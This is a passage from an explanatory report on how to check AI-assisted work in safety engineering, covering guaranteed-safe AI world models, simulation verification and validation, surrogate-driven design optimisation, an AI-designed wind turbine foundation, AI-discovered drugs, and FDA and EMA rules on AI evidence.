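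Dalrymple's other two reasons for the change were that results come faster in information technology and that AI is making sophisticated cyberattacks available to more people. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use the internet to send signals that once travelled over dedicated wires. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect these connections, building on DARPA's work with verified helicopter software. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

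The early projects on physical systems were allowed to finish. ARIA highlights one of them, SAILS, which works on medicine supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. This groundwork is useful, but it hasn't yet produced a guarantee about a working supply chain.

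The round ARIA cancelled was the one meant to try guarantees for physical systems in real use. ARIA did not cite a failure of these guarantees as a reason for cancelling it. ARIA still lists grid balancing and clinical trial design as possible demonstrations, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

The move also takes the programme into the area where world models are easiest to write. For a piece of software, the model can be little more than the permitted inputs and a list of what an attacker can do. Even this model can omit something important. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

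### What if the world model is wrong?

In the grid example, the 1 per cent limit depends on returns being ten times as likely as breakdowns. If they are only five times as likely, the true chance of running out is 4 per cent. Checking the algebra would not expose this error, because the algebra is still correct.

Grid engineers can count breakdowns, but in biology the facts that matter may be unknown. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on details of human cells that somebody has to observe. In social settings, people also react to the system. Once drivers get used to self-driving cars, for example, they may drive more aggressively around them, which would undermine a guarantee based on how they drove before.

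One reply is to build the uncertainty into the model. Suppose the engineers can't justify the figure of ten but are confident that returns are always at least five times as likely as breakdowns. They can then use *V* = 1/5ᵏ, which never rises on average as long as the ratio stays at five or more, even if it changes every hour. With two spares *V* is 1/25, so the guarantee becomes 4 per cent. This is weaker, but the engineers no longer need to know the exact ratio. Such models use imprecise probabilities, which are ranges instead of single figures.

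Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people in a similar way. The model would list things a person might do, without probabilities, and the proof would have to hold for all of them. But if the list includes jumping in front of the car at any moment, no moving car can be proven safe. If the list leaves that out, the guarantee doesn't cover a pedestrian who jumps.

They also give a formula for the case where the model itself may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most *ε* at each step, a controller that is provably safe in the model is safe for *n* steps in the real world with a probability of at least

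(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

A flight computer that acts ten times a second takes 360,000 steps in ten hours. With *ε* at one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 70 per cent chance of a safe flight. To reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure, *ε* would have to be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. The formula overstates the risk, since most errors in a model do no harm. But a proof about the controller still has to be backed by evidence about the model, and tests can't supply that evidence for error rates this low.

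Dalrymple and colleagues also reply more generally that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write one, though a precise figure such as 1 per cent may give people more confidence than the assumptions deserve. They also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger to humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This seems less convincing for safety-critical products, because a guarantee has to cover everything that might happen, while a plan needs only one route that works. A drug can also harm people without anyone having planned it.

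**Run-time monitoring** can detect some errors after the system goes into service. Ammann wants software that compares incoming observations with the world model and warns people when the two don't match. On the train, a monitor could measure how well the brakes work. If wet leaves reduced braking from 1 to 0.7 metres per second squared and the guard stopped the train at the last moment, the train would pass the signal by about 90 metres. A monitor that detected the weak braking earlier in the journey could make the guard intervene sooner.

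Monitoring helps less when harm can come before the evidence. In 100 hours, the grid should have about 9 breakdowns if the ratio is ten and about 17 if it is five, so the engineers would probably become suspicious. But more than two-thirds of the 4 per cent risk falls in the first two hours, when both spares may fail one after the other.

The last reply is to stay with problems that people understand. Dalrymple's original plan was to choose domains with a solid scientific consensus, good measurements and no extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, where the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts, as it does in a power grid. The plan still listed epidemics and clinical trials as possible domains, although both depend on biology and how people behave. Ammann's 2026 plan is more cautious about scientific models of this sort, including those of epidemics, ecosystems and economies.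 It does not aim to certify AI that acts on them, and it suggests that the verifier may have to check whether such a model is consistent rather than correct.

Bloomfield and Rushby have a different objection, which applies even in a well-understood domain. They find that guaranteed safe AI explicitly covers only three of the eight steps in conventional safety engineering: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system against them. It leaves out analyzing hazards, checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, and making the overall safety case. They consider these the hardest steps and the most likely to fail. For example, a proof about the train would not reveal that nobody had considered a signal showing green when it should be red.

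## How are AI-designed structures and machines checked by simulation and test?

Engineers check a wing spar or a ship's hull by calculating how it will bend, vibrate and wear under expected loads, then loading a real one, or part of one, to see whether the calculation was right. They rarely have a proof that the structure will hold. The calculation is a kind of world model, and AI can now run it thousands of times to search for a better design.

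Most such calculations use the finite element method. A program divides the structure into a mesh of small pieces, called elements, assumes that each one behaves in a simple way, and solves for all of them together. The output is a coloured map of stresses, and a reader cannot tell from its appearance whether it is correct.

### What makes a simulation credible

The usual reference for solid structures is V&V 10, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Solid Mechanics* (2019), which provides a common vocabulary and general guidance. *An Overview of the ASME Guide for Verification and Validation* (Schwer, 2006) explains the first edition, which came from a committee that Schwer chaired.

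V&V 10 applies the words "verification" and "validation" to the simulation instead of the product. Verification means showing that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation means showing that those equations describe the real structure well enough for the simulation's purpose.

To look for errors in the program, developers can invent an answer and work backwards. For a uniform beam, the equation is

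*EI* × (fourth derivative of *y*) = *w*

where *y* is how far the beam bends at a distance *x* along it, *EI* is its stiffness and *w* is the load on each metre. If a developer chooses *y* = sin *x*, the fourth derivative is also sin *x*, so the load must be *EI* sin *x*. The developer gives the program that load, with matching conditions at the ends of the beam, and the program should return sin *x*.

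A correct program can still give a wrong answer if the mesh is too coarse, so engineers repeat the calculation with smaller elements. Suppose a wing tip bends by 96 mm on a coarse mesh, 99 mm when the elements are half as wide, and 99.75 mm when their width is halved again. The second change, 0.75 mm, is a quarter of the first, 3 mm. If each further halving also cuts the change to a quarter, all further refinement will add only another 0.25 mm, and the answer will converge on 100 mm. Schwer thought the lack of such studies might be the largest omission in verification, even though they are fairly easy to do.

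Validating a model requires an experiment. Schwer advises withholding the results from the modellers until they have made their prediction, because people tend to adjust a model until it matches, which calibrates the model to the test rather than validating it. The experiment also has to record details that ordinary tests leave out, such as the actual strength of a steel plate, which may be much higher than the minimum for its grade. Since both the test and the simulation are uncertain, the conclusion should give the difference between them with a margin and a confidence level, such as 18 per cent, plus or minus 6, with 85 per cent confidence.

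How accurate a simulation must be depends on the decision it informs. For medical devices, ASME's V&V 40 standard starts from the context of use, which is the exact question the model is used to answer and how much that answer counts in the decision. According to ASME's *Modeling and Simulation*, how much credibility the model needs depends on how far the decision relies on it and what would happen if the decision were wrong.

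*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to a titanium plate that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. The plate is an ordinary commercial product, but the method doesn't depend on who designed it. If the simulation is the only evidence that extra screw holes won't weaken the plate, its results must be within 5 per cent of bending tests on the existing plate. If the simulation only supports physical tests of plates with new curves, 10 per cent is enough.

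Park and Lee bent five plates, discarded one result because the plate slipped, and compared the average of the rest with the simulation on five measures. The largest difference was 4.7 per cent, in the force needed to bend the plate by 10 mm. That is just inside the stricter limit, but the difference depends on the friction coefficient used in the model for contact between the plate and the rollers that bend it. Park and Lee tried values from 0.05 to 0.3 and kept 0.1 because it matched the tests most closely. At 0.05, the difference would have been 9 per cent. By Schwer's definition, they had partly calibrated the model to the tests meant to validate it.

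### Why optimisers find a simulator's errors

A 5 per cent simulation error may be harmless if an engineer chose the design for other reasons. It matters more when a program searches for the design with the best simulated result, since the program may pick a design only because the simulator underestimates its stress.

Suppose 1,000 candidate brackets all have a true peak stress of 100 megapascals (MPa), and the simulator makes random errors with a standard deviation of 5 MPa. For a bracket picked at random, the simulated stress is right on average. But the lowest of the 1,000 results will typically be about 84 MPa. It would be about 92 MPa with ten candidates and about 76 MPa with a million. Searching more candidates makes the best result look better, even though every bracket has the same true stress.

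Real errors are partly systematic. They are often largest for unusual shapes, and an optimiser that follows every apparent improvement can end up choosing one of them.

AI adds to the risk by making simulation much faster. A surrogate model is a fast approximation, often a neural network, trained on results from a slower simulator. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) collects aerodynamic design problems with a surrogate for each. Simulating the air around one car takes about 90 processor-hours, while the surrogate takes about 72 seconds. An optimiser can therefore try thousands of shapes, but the surrogate adds its own errors to the simulator's and is least reliable for shapes unlike those in its training data.

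A surrogate's average error is a poor guide to its error on the design an optimiser chooses. Fazliani and colleagues used a surrogate with an average drag error as low as 0.37 per cent to find the wing section with the highest ratio of lift to drag. Its predicted ratio was about 9 per cent off for the best design and up to 18 per cent off for some others. The researchers suggest that dividing lift by drag magnifies errors, and that these designs were at the edge of the range where the surrogate was reliable. On a car problem, every optimiser produced designs with very low predicted drag but unrealistic, drooping rears.

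The same problem occurs in electronics design. In *EngiBench* (2025), the best power-circuit designs found with surrogates performed very differently in the circuit simulator than the surrogates predicted. *HFORD* (2026), a paper on microchip components, uses the term "optimization illusion" for a design that meets its target according to an accurate surrogate but misses it in the full simulation.

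One remedy is to run the full simulator on the designs that the optimiser selects and retrain the surrogate on the results. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026) did this for power modules, which switch large electric currents. At first, the surrogate's predictions of stress in the ceramic layer were about a quarter too low for the designs with the lowest predicted stress. Two rounds of retraining removed most of the error for the best compromise designs. However, the search never found a design with less ceramic stress than the best one already in the database.

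Another approach is to keep the optimiser within the range where the surrogate works. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed glider wings together with the way the glider flies. They accepted a wing only if the surrogate's own confidence score stayed high in every condition the planned flight would pass through.

Neither remedy corrects errors in the full simulator. In the power-module study, its predictions of how much the module would warp differed from measurements by 15 to 34 per cent. An optimiser using the simulator directly could exploit those errors too, and rerunning it wouldn't reveal them. Detecting them requires a measurement or a second simulator with different weaknesses.

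### An AI-designed foundation for a floating wind turbine

Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, describe The AI Engineer, a system that designed the floating steel foundation of a 20-megawatt (MW) offshore wind turbine. A language model runs conventional engineering programs and uses their results to decide what to do next:

1. The model turns a written request into a structured specification that covers the owner's wishes, the sea conditions at the site and the industry's rules.
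2. An optimiser starts with a block of material. It removes parts that carry little load and adds material where stress is high, until an efficient layout remains.
3. Another program widens the layout to suit a 20 MW turbine.
4. A second optimiser adjusts the diameter and thickness of the steel tubes to save weight, within limits on tilt, strength, vibration and fatigue.
5. A simulator called Zwind calculates how the foundation responds to wind, waves, its mooring lines and the turbine's controls, in normal operation and in extreme seas.
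6. The system produces drawings and a report, and a program called the Automated Reviewer scores the design.

If a mesh fails, a solver stops or the design breaks a limit, the system chooses from a fixed set of corrections and repeats the stage. The search ends when the design meets every limit in simulation and scores at least 85 out of 100, with no part of the score below 60. Running Zwind on every combination of tube sizes would take too long, so the second optimiser uses a quicker calculation before the full simulation.

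Yu and colleagues compared the AI's design with TuQiang, a 20 MW demonstration design that more than 200 researchers and engineers developed over two years. The AI's design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per MW instead of 278, a saving of 8.1 per cent, or 450 tonnes in all. In simulation, it stayed within its limits for strength, fatigue, vibration and mooring tension.

They also report that it would cost 8.1 per cent less per kilowatt, but this doesn't appear to be separate evidence. The figure of 18,197 yuan is exactly TuQiang's 19,800 multiplied by the ratio of the two steel weights, so the estimate seems to assume that cost is proportional to steel weight.

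The steel saving is a striking result for a system that took about three person-months to set up. But the main figures come from single runs of the simulators, so it is unclear how much of the 8.1 per cent is within their margin of error. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation co-wrote the paper, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

### Does the approval validate the reviewer?

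Yu and colleagues submitted their highest-scoring candidate design, with 91 points, to the China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. Its experts asked three rounds of questions, first about the overall design and its stability, then about strength and fatigue, and finally about the moorings and extreme conditions. Yu and colleagues responded with further analyses and design revisions, and the society then granted an Approval in Principle.

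That approval means the concept meets the relevant rules and is a sound basis for detailed design. It does not cover the detailed design, fabrication or installation, and the foundation would still need final approval.

Yu and colleagues conclude much more broadly that the approval proves the Automated Reviewer faithfully predicts professional regulatory judgement, and that the system can therefore screen thousands of new designs without outside review. One approval is very weak evidence for this. If a share *p* of the designs that score above 85 would be approved, a single submission has a probability *p* of success. The reasoning behind the 3/*n* bound for failure-free tests then gives a 95 per cent lower bound on *p* of only 5 per cent, so the result is compatible with 19 out of 20 high-scoring designs being rejected. Fourteen approvals from 14 submissions would support an approval rate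 of at least 80 per cent.

Even that wouldn't show that the score separates good designs from bad ones, because nobody submitted a design that scored below 85. The threshold is the 90th percentile among reference projects that had already passed regulatory review, so about nine in ten of them would fall short of it. The threshold therefore seems to measure whether a design is competitive more than whether a regulator would accept it. The design also changed during the review, so the approved version was not exactly the one that scored 91.

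What goes into the score points the same way:

| Part of the score | Weight |
|---|---|
| Steel per MW | 30% |
| Cost per kilowatt | 25% |
| Power capacity | 15% |
| Ease of construction | 15% |
| Fatigue life | 15% |

A design with the lowest permitted fatigue score, 60, and full marks for everything else would score 94. Using less steel raises the score, although thinner steel can reduce safety margins. The simulations enforce the strength and stability limits separately, so the reviewer is mostly ranking designs that have already met them. Ranking these designs is a sensible use of the reviewer, but it is much less ambitious than predicting approval.

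Yu and colleagues also tested the reviewer on the 11 real floating wind projects they had used to calibrate it. They scored each project a second time against published industry rules and found a rank correlation of 0.717 between the two sets of scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They produced both sets of scores themselves, so the correlation doesn't measure agreement with regulators' decisions. With only 11 projects, the 95 per cent confidence interval is also wide, from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

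### A low stress that did not count as a pass

Tan was stricter with a simpler structure, an aluminium wing spar. To test the scheme for choosing a check for each piece of work, Tan divided the spar's analysis into 17 units and set the acceptance rules before starting.

In only one unit did AI produce a result that had to pass an automatic check. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry, without seeing the checker or an engineer's existing version. The checker measured outlines, holes, stiffeners and areas, and all 23 checks passed on the first attempt. Tan had already tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately altered versions of the engineer's design, and it gave the expected result every time. Tan notes that one success does not show how reliably the model writes such programs.

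Conventional software then calculated the stresses. To pass, a stress had to be below the limit and change by no more than 5 per cent between the medium and fine meshes. In the flange, the part of the spar that carries most of the bending, the peak stress was 246.5 MPa on the fine mesh, about half the limit of 469 MPa. But it was 182.6 MPa on the medium mesh, a difference of 25.9 per cent of the fine-mesh value, so Tan didn't accept the stress result. Three more rises of the same proportion would take the stress past the limit.

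The cause was probably the model rather than the spar. The calculated stress at an idealised clamp or sharp corner can keep rising however fine the mesh becomes. Tan had expected this at the root, where the model clamps the spar. The peak stress there was 255, 299 and 340 MPa on three successive meshes, so the increase barely shrank, from 44 to 41 MPa. The rule therefore excluded the area around the clamp. But the highest remaining stress was at the other end, where the model applies the load, and the rule did not exclude that area.

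After recording the verdict, Tan checked the flange away from both ends. The stress there changed by only about 0.2 per cent, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa, but a similar check didn't resolve a convergence problem in the stiffeners. Tan left the rule unchanged rather than rewriting it to declare a pass, referred the stress results to engineering judgement, and recorded the gap as something to fix before another run. The design passed the buckling check, with a calculated buckling load at least 4.8 times the applied load, against a required 1.5. The buckling load hardly changed with the mesh. Of the 17 units, 12 passed, three needed judgement and two had no pass-or-fail result.

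The AI Engineer is more flexible about convergence. If a solver fails to converge, the system may relax the tolerance, among other permitted corrections. This is a different kind of convergence from Tan's, and relaxing the tolerance may be reasonable, but it can also make the answer less accurate. The system logs its changes, so a reviewer could check how often it relaxed the tolerance and how much that affected the result.

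### What is left for physical tests

Neither study includes a physical test of the AI's design. Tan doesn't claim that the calculated stresses match those in a real spar. Yu and colleagues say that studying breaking waves and the slamming of water against the hull requires wave-basin tests or fluid simulations that take an extreme amount of computation. They also say that any claim that the foundation would survive a typhoon requires a full-scale prototype.

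These tests matter more when a design is novel. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) explains that a model's predictions deserve more confidence the closer its validation experiments are to the case in question. Tests on one rib plate are good evidence about a similar plate with an extra hole. If an AI finds an unfamiliar layout for a floating foundation, tests on older layouts are weaker evidence about it, even if the simulator predicted all those test results well.

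Some designs are also much easier to test physically than others. Park and Lee's machine took less than four minutes to bend a rib plate by 10 mm, so a manufacturer could easily test every promising design. By contrast, the floating foundation would contain more than 5,000 tonnes of steel. For large structures, V&V 10 recommends validating the parts first and working up to the whole. Engineers could test welded joints in a laboratory and a scale model in a basin before building a prototype. If an AI then changed the hull but kept the joints, the joint tests would still be useful, though the engineers would probably have to repeat the basin tests.

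## Can AI speed up drug development without weakening the evidence?

Finding out whether a drug works takes months or years, because developers have to give it to patients and compare them with similar patients who don't get it.

AI can help both in drug discovery and in trials and manufacturing, but it affects the evidence differently in each. In discovery, AI proposes a molecule and trials then test it. The trials provide the same quality of evidence whether an AI or a chemist proposed the molecule, so people don't need to trust the AI to trust the results. In trials and manufacturing, AI output can become part of the evidence. For example, an AI might read the scans that show whether patients improved, or decide which vials leave the factory, and its mistakes could make the evidence wrong.

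### How far AI-designed drugs have come

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to choose a protein called TNIK as the drug's target and another to design a molecule that blocks it.

Drugs normally go through three phases of trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety in a small group, phase 2 looks for a suitable dose and early signs of benefit, and phase 3 tests whether the drug works in a larger group. In *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, rentosertib's developers report a phase 1 trial of the drug in 78 healthy people. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the phase 2a trial that followed in China, whose stated purpose was to evaluate safety and tolerability. Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients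 to 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients kept taking their usual medicines during the trial.

The result that drew attention was the change in forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. Patients on 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 mL on average, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL, according to *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* notes that the gain exceeds the smallest change usually considered to matter to patients, about 80 mL.

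The difference between the two groups is about 119 mL, but each had only about 18 patients. If *s* is the standard deviation of individual patients' changes, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference is roughly

1.96 × *s* × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 0.65*s*

So if *s* is above about 180 mL, the margin is wider than the difference, and chance could plausibly explain the result. The 60 mg group was also the best of three, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is, as when an optimiser picks a bracket. Insilico emphasises that the benefit rose with the dose, but two of the three groups took the same total amount each day.

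Reviews don't always report the number carefully. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* presents 98.4 mL as a statistically significant improvement over placebo, but 98.4 mL is the change from the patients' own starting point.

The *Scoping Review* mentions rare cases of liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. *TechBio 3.0* reports no serious adverse events related to treatment in the highest-dose group, but seeing none in 18 patients is compatible with a true rate of around 15 per cent.

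Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose in a larger, phase 3 trial. The company plans to enrol 320 patients and treat them for 52 weeks, with neither patients nor doctors knowing who is on placebo (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). According to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, the trial will take place at 47 centres in China, and its main measure will be how fast patients lose lung capacity over a year. This should settle most of the doubts about the earlier trial's size and length, but not whether the results apply to patients outside China.

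Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to approval. Its maker, Takeda, says the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its application and aims to decide in the first quarter of 2027. Takeda (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, 71 and 69 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 and 13 per cent on placebo and 32 and 30 per cent on apremilast, an existing pill. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. Serious adverse events were more common on zasocitinib, at 3.0 per cent against less than 1 per cent on placebo, and the FDA will have to weigh them against the benefit.

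How much AI contributed is less clear. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes the drug as designed with AI but doesn't explain what the AI did. Other drugs already blocked TYK2, the protein this one targets, so AI did not have to find a new target as it did for rentosertib. This hardly matters for patients, because the trials would be just as convincing if no AI had been involved.

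AI could still weaken the evidence indirectly by sending many more candidates into trials. Under the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of appearing to work in a phase 3 trial. If 200 useless drugs entered phase 3, about five would pass a single trial by luck. If each had to pass two independent trials, the chance would fall to 1 in 1,600, and probably none would pass both. Faster discovery is therefore a reason to keep requiring a second trial, or a stronger result from a single trial.

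### Which stages became faster?

Insilico, the developer of rentosertib, reports that it took about 18 months to get from discovering the drug's target to choosing a molecule for preclinical development. *TechBio 3.0* puts the usual time at three to five years, so the saving would be about 1.5 to 3.5 years. Insilico measured the 18 months itself, on a project it had good reason to publicise. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about that figure and about a reported cost of only $150,000.

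The trials have not become shorter in the same way. A 52-week trial takes 52 weeks after the last patient joins, however quickly an AI designed the molecule. Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase 3 trial of rentosertib, expects approval three to four years after the trial's start if things go well, which means late 2029 at the earliest. Even counting only from February 2023, when the FDA gave the drug orphan status (a set of incentives for rare-disease drugs), approval would have taken more than six and a half years.

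To save much more time, AI would have to help with the trials themselves. Some ways of doing this remain valid even if the AI is wrong.

### Adjusting a trial for predicted outcomes

Suppose a trial randomly assigns 400 patients with lung disease to a drug or a placebo. Some patients would get worse faster than others whichever they took, and one group may contain more of these patients by chance. This makes the comparison noisy, which is the main reason the trial needs so many patients.

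Before treatment starts, an AI could predict from each patient's scans and medical history how much lung capacity that patient will lose on placebo. Analysts can then correct for the luck of the draw:

adjusted benefit = difference in outcomes − *b* × difference in predictions

Suppose the drug group loses 100 mL and the placebo group 180 mL, an apparent benefit of 80 mL. But the AI had predicted that the drug group would lose 30 mL less than the placebo group even without the drug. The analysts use the trial data to estimate *b*, which is how much outcomes typically change for each 1 mL change in the prediction. If *b* is 1, they subtract the full 30 mL, and the adjusted benefit is 50 mL.

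The method doesn't rely on accurate predictions. Because assignment is random, the two groups have the same predictions on average, so the correction would average zero over many repetitions of the trial. If the AI's predictions are 100 mL too optimistic for everyone, the error is the same in both groups and cancels. If the predictions are worthless, *b* will be close to zero and the result will be close to the ordinary comparison.

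Good predictions reduce the noise. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the outcomes, *τ* that of the predictions, and *ρ* the correlation between the two within each group. After the correction, the variance for each patient is

*σ*² − 2*bρστ* + *b*²*τ*²

This variance is smallest when *b* = *ρσ*/*τ*, where it equals *σ*²(1 − *ρ*²). The adjustment therefore cuts the variance by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls by a quarter, so 300 patients give as precise an estimate as 400 would without the adjustment.

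| Correlation between prediction and outcome | Patients needed to match 400 without adjustment |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.3 | 364 |
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 204 |
| 0.9 | 76 |

The predictions must use only information from before the random assignment. If the AI's inputs included patients' health after a month on the drug, its predictions would include part of the drug's effect, and the analysts would subtract that part from the result. The analysts must also finalize the model and the method of analysis before they see any outcomes. Otherwise they could try ten models and report the one that makes the drug look best. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to train the model on earlier patients and freeze it before the trial begins.

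The calculation applies to averages, such as the average loss of lung capacity. With some other measures, such as odds ratios, adjustment also changes which effect the trial estimates, so the analysts have to specify the effect they mean.

A poor AI can still do harm by leading the company to enrol too few patients. Suppose the company enrols 300 because it expects a correlation of 0.5, but the true figure is 0.2. The trial will be about as precise as an unadjusted trial with 312 patients, instead of the 400 the company planned for. This won't bias the trial in the drug's favour, but it makes the trial more likely to miss a real benefit. A cautious company would plan for a lower correlation than it hopes for.

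The time saved is mostly in recruitment. With a correlation of 0.5, a trial the size of rentosertib's would need 240 patients instead of 320. If its centres together enrolled 20 patients a month, it would finish four months sooner, though each patient would still need 52 weeks of treatment. A smaller trial also provides less evidence about side effects. If none of 160 patients on a drug has a particular reaction, its true rate is probably below 1.9 per cent. With 120 patients, that limit rises to 2.5 per cent, and predicting lung capacity doesn't lower it.

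### Correcting AI labels with a hand-checked sample

AI can also save time by measuring outcomes. Suppose researchers have 10,000 patient records and want to know what share of patients had a disease flare-up. Specialists would need months to read all the records. An AI labels each record 1 for a flare-up and 0 for none, and its labels average 0.30.

The researchers shouldn't simply report 30 per cent, because the AI may miss flare-ups or see ones that didn't happen. Instead, specialists read 500 records chosen at random. In 30 of them the AI missed a flare-up, and in 10 it reported one that hadn't happened. On average the AI's labels are therefore too low by (30 − 10)/500 = 0.04, and the corrected estimate is

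0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Its estimates are right on average however inaccurate the AI is, because the random sample measures the AI's average error and the calculation removes it.

The AI's accuracy affects only the margin of error. Using the 500 checked records alone, the researchers would know the share to within about 4.2 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. With the AI's labels, the margin falls to about 2.6 points. Without AI, they would have had to read more than 1,200 records to get the same margin. The margin is smaller with AI because the AI's errors, which occur in 8 per cent of records, vary much less from record to record than the flare-ups do.

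If the AI is inaccurate enough, using it makes the estimate less precise. If it had missed 110 flare-ups in the sample and reported 90 that hadn't happened, the average correction would still be 0.04, but the margin would be about 5.6 points. Researchers can guard against this by giving the AI's labels a weight, which works like *b* in the trial adjustment. If the labels are poor, the weight falls towards zero and the researchers rely on the checked records.

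The checked records must be a random sample of the records in question. If specialists check only the easy ones, or those from one hospital, the correction may not apply to the rest. The AI must not have trained on the 500 checked records, and the specialists' labels must be right. It is safer if they label each record before seeing the AI's answer. As with Tan's calibrated admission, the result applies to the whole set rather than to any one patient, and it no longer holds if the model or the kind of patient changes.

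A trial that compares two groups needs a checked sample of records from each. Suppose the drug has no effect on flare-ups, and the true rate is 34 per cent in both groups, but the drug changes how the records read, so the AI misses more flare-ups among patients who take it. The AI's labels might give a rate of 30 per cent on placebo and 24 per cent on the drug, which looks like a benefit of 6 points. Adding the average correction of 7 points to both rates would leave that false benefit in place, but adding 4 points to the placebo rate and 10 to the drug rate would bring both to 34 per cent.

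### When simulated patients replace real ones

A bolder proposal is to replace some or all of the placebo patients with a model trained on past patients. The model predicts what would have happened to each treated patient without the drug. Trials could then recruit far fewer patients, and patients may prefer a trial in which nobody gets a placebo.

Here the result depends directly on the model. Suppose treated patients lose 100 mL of lung capacity and the model predicts that they would have lost 180 mL untreated, so the drug seems to save 80 mL. If they would really have lost only 130 mL, then 50 of the 80 mL is the model's error. Random assignment can't cancel this error, because there is no placebo group in which it would also appear. Enrolling more patients doesn't remove it either, and only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

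Such errors are easy to make. Ordinary care may have improved since the model's training data were collected, or people who volunteer for trials may be healthier than other patients. Patients who know they are getting a new drug may also try harder on a breathing test.

A compromise is to keep a small placebo group and add simulated patients to it. The real patients then provide only a weak check on the model. If individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 200 mL, the average from 50 placebo patients is accurate only to within about 55 mL, so the 50 mL error above could easily go unnoticed.

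Companies use the term "digital twin" both for predictions used to adjust the results of a randomised trial and for simulated patients who replace a control group. Only in the second case does the validity of the result depend on the model being accurate. Simulated controls may still be the best option when a disease is so rare that a randomised trial would never finish, or when giving a placebo would be unethical. The company then needs strong evidence that the model is accurate for these particular patients.

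### How the FDA and EMA judge AI evidence

The FDA's proposed way of judging such evidence is in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that the guidance proposes seven steps for assessing whether a model's output is credible for a specific context of use, an idea that also appears in ASME's standard for simulating medical devices. For a company that wants to replace its placebo group with simulated patients, the steps might look like this:

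1. Define the question. Does the drug slow the loss of lung capacity?
2. Define the context of use. The model's predictions will take the place of a placebo group.
3. Assess the risk. It is high, because the answer depends almost entirely on the model and an error could put a useless drug on the market.
4. Plan how to establish credibility. The model might have to predict the results of placebo patients in recent trials that it has never seen, within a stated error.
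5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results, including any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use. If it isn't, the company could gather more evidence or rely on the model less, for instance by adding a real placebo group.

If the company used the same model only to adjust a randomised trial, the risk in step 3 would be much lower, and the company would need much less evidence for the model. The guidance covers AI that supports regulatory decisions, so it barely applies to a model that only proposed the molecule.

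The FDA issued the guidance as a draft in January 2025 and does not seem to have finalized it. The European Medicines Agency's notes from a June 2026 meeting call it draft guidance (EMA, 2026), and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists only the January 2025 version. Companies can use the guidance to plan their discussions with the FDA, but it doesn't bind them.

In January 2026 the two agencies jointly published ten principles for using AI in drug development. FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* presents them as points that companies "can consider". They include a clear context of use, a risk-based approach, data governance, and management of the model over its whole life cycle. Few people would object to these, but they don't specify how accurate a company's model has to be.

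Industry representatives raised this problem at a meeting in February 2026, according to EMA's published notes (2026). They asked for templates, checklists and examples. Regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible, because much depends on context and the company remains responsible for its own evidence. The EU's guidance on AI in clinical development is not due until 2027. After another meeting in October 2026, ICT&health's *Zoektocht naar Europese regels voor AI in geneesmiddelenonderzoek* (2026) noted that faster analysis does not necessarily mean faster approval, since developers still have to demonstrate quality, safety and efficacy.

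### AI in the factory

The rules for manufacturing are more specific. Every batch a factory makes has to be the same drug that the trials tested, so an AI that wrongly passes a contaminated vial can harm patients even if the trials were flawless.

The EU's proposed rules are in *Annex 22*, a draft addition to its guidelines on good manufacturing practice. The European Commission prepared it with PIC/S, through which national medicines inspectorates coordinate their work. *Annex 22* covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, large language models and models that keep learning "should not be used" for critical work. In other work, a qualified person must make sure that a generative model's output is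 suitable for its purpose.

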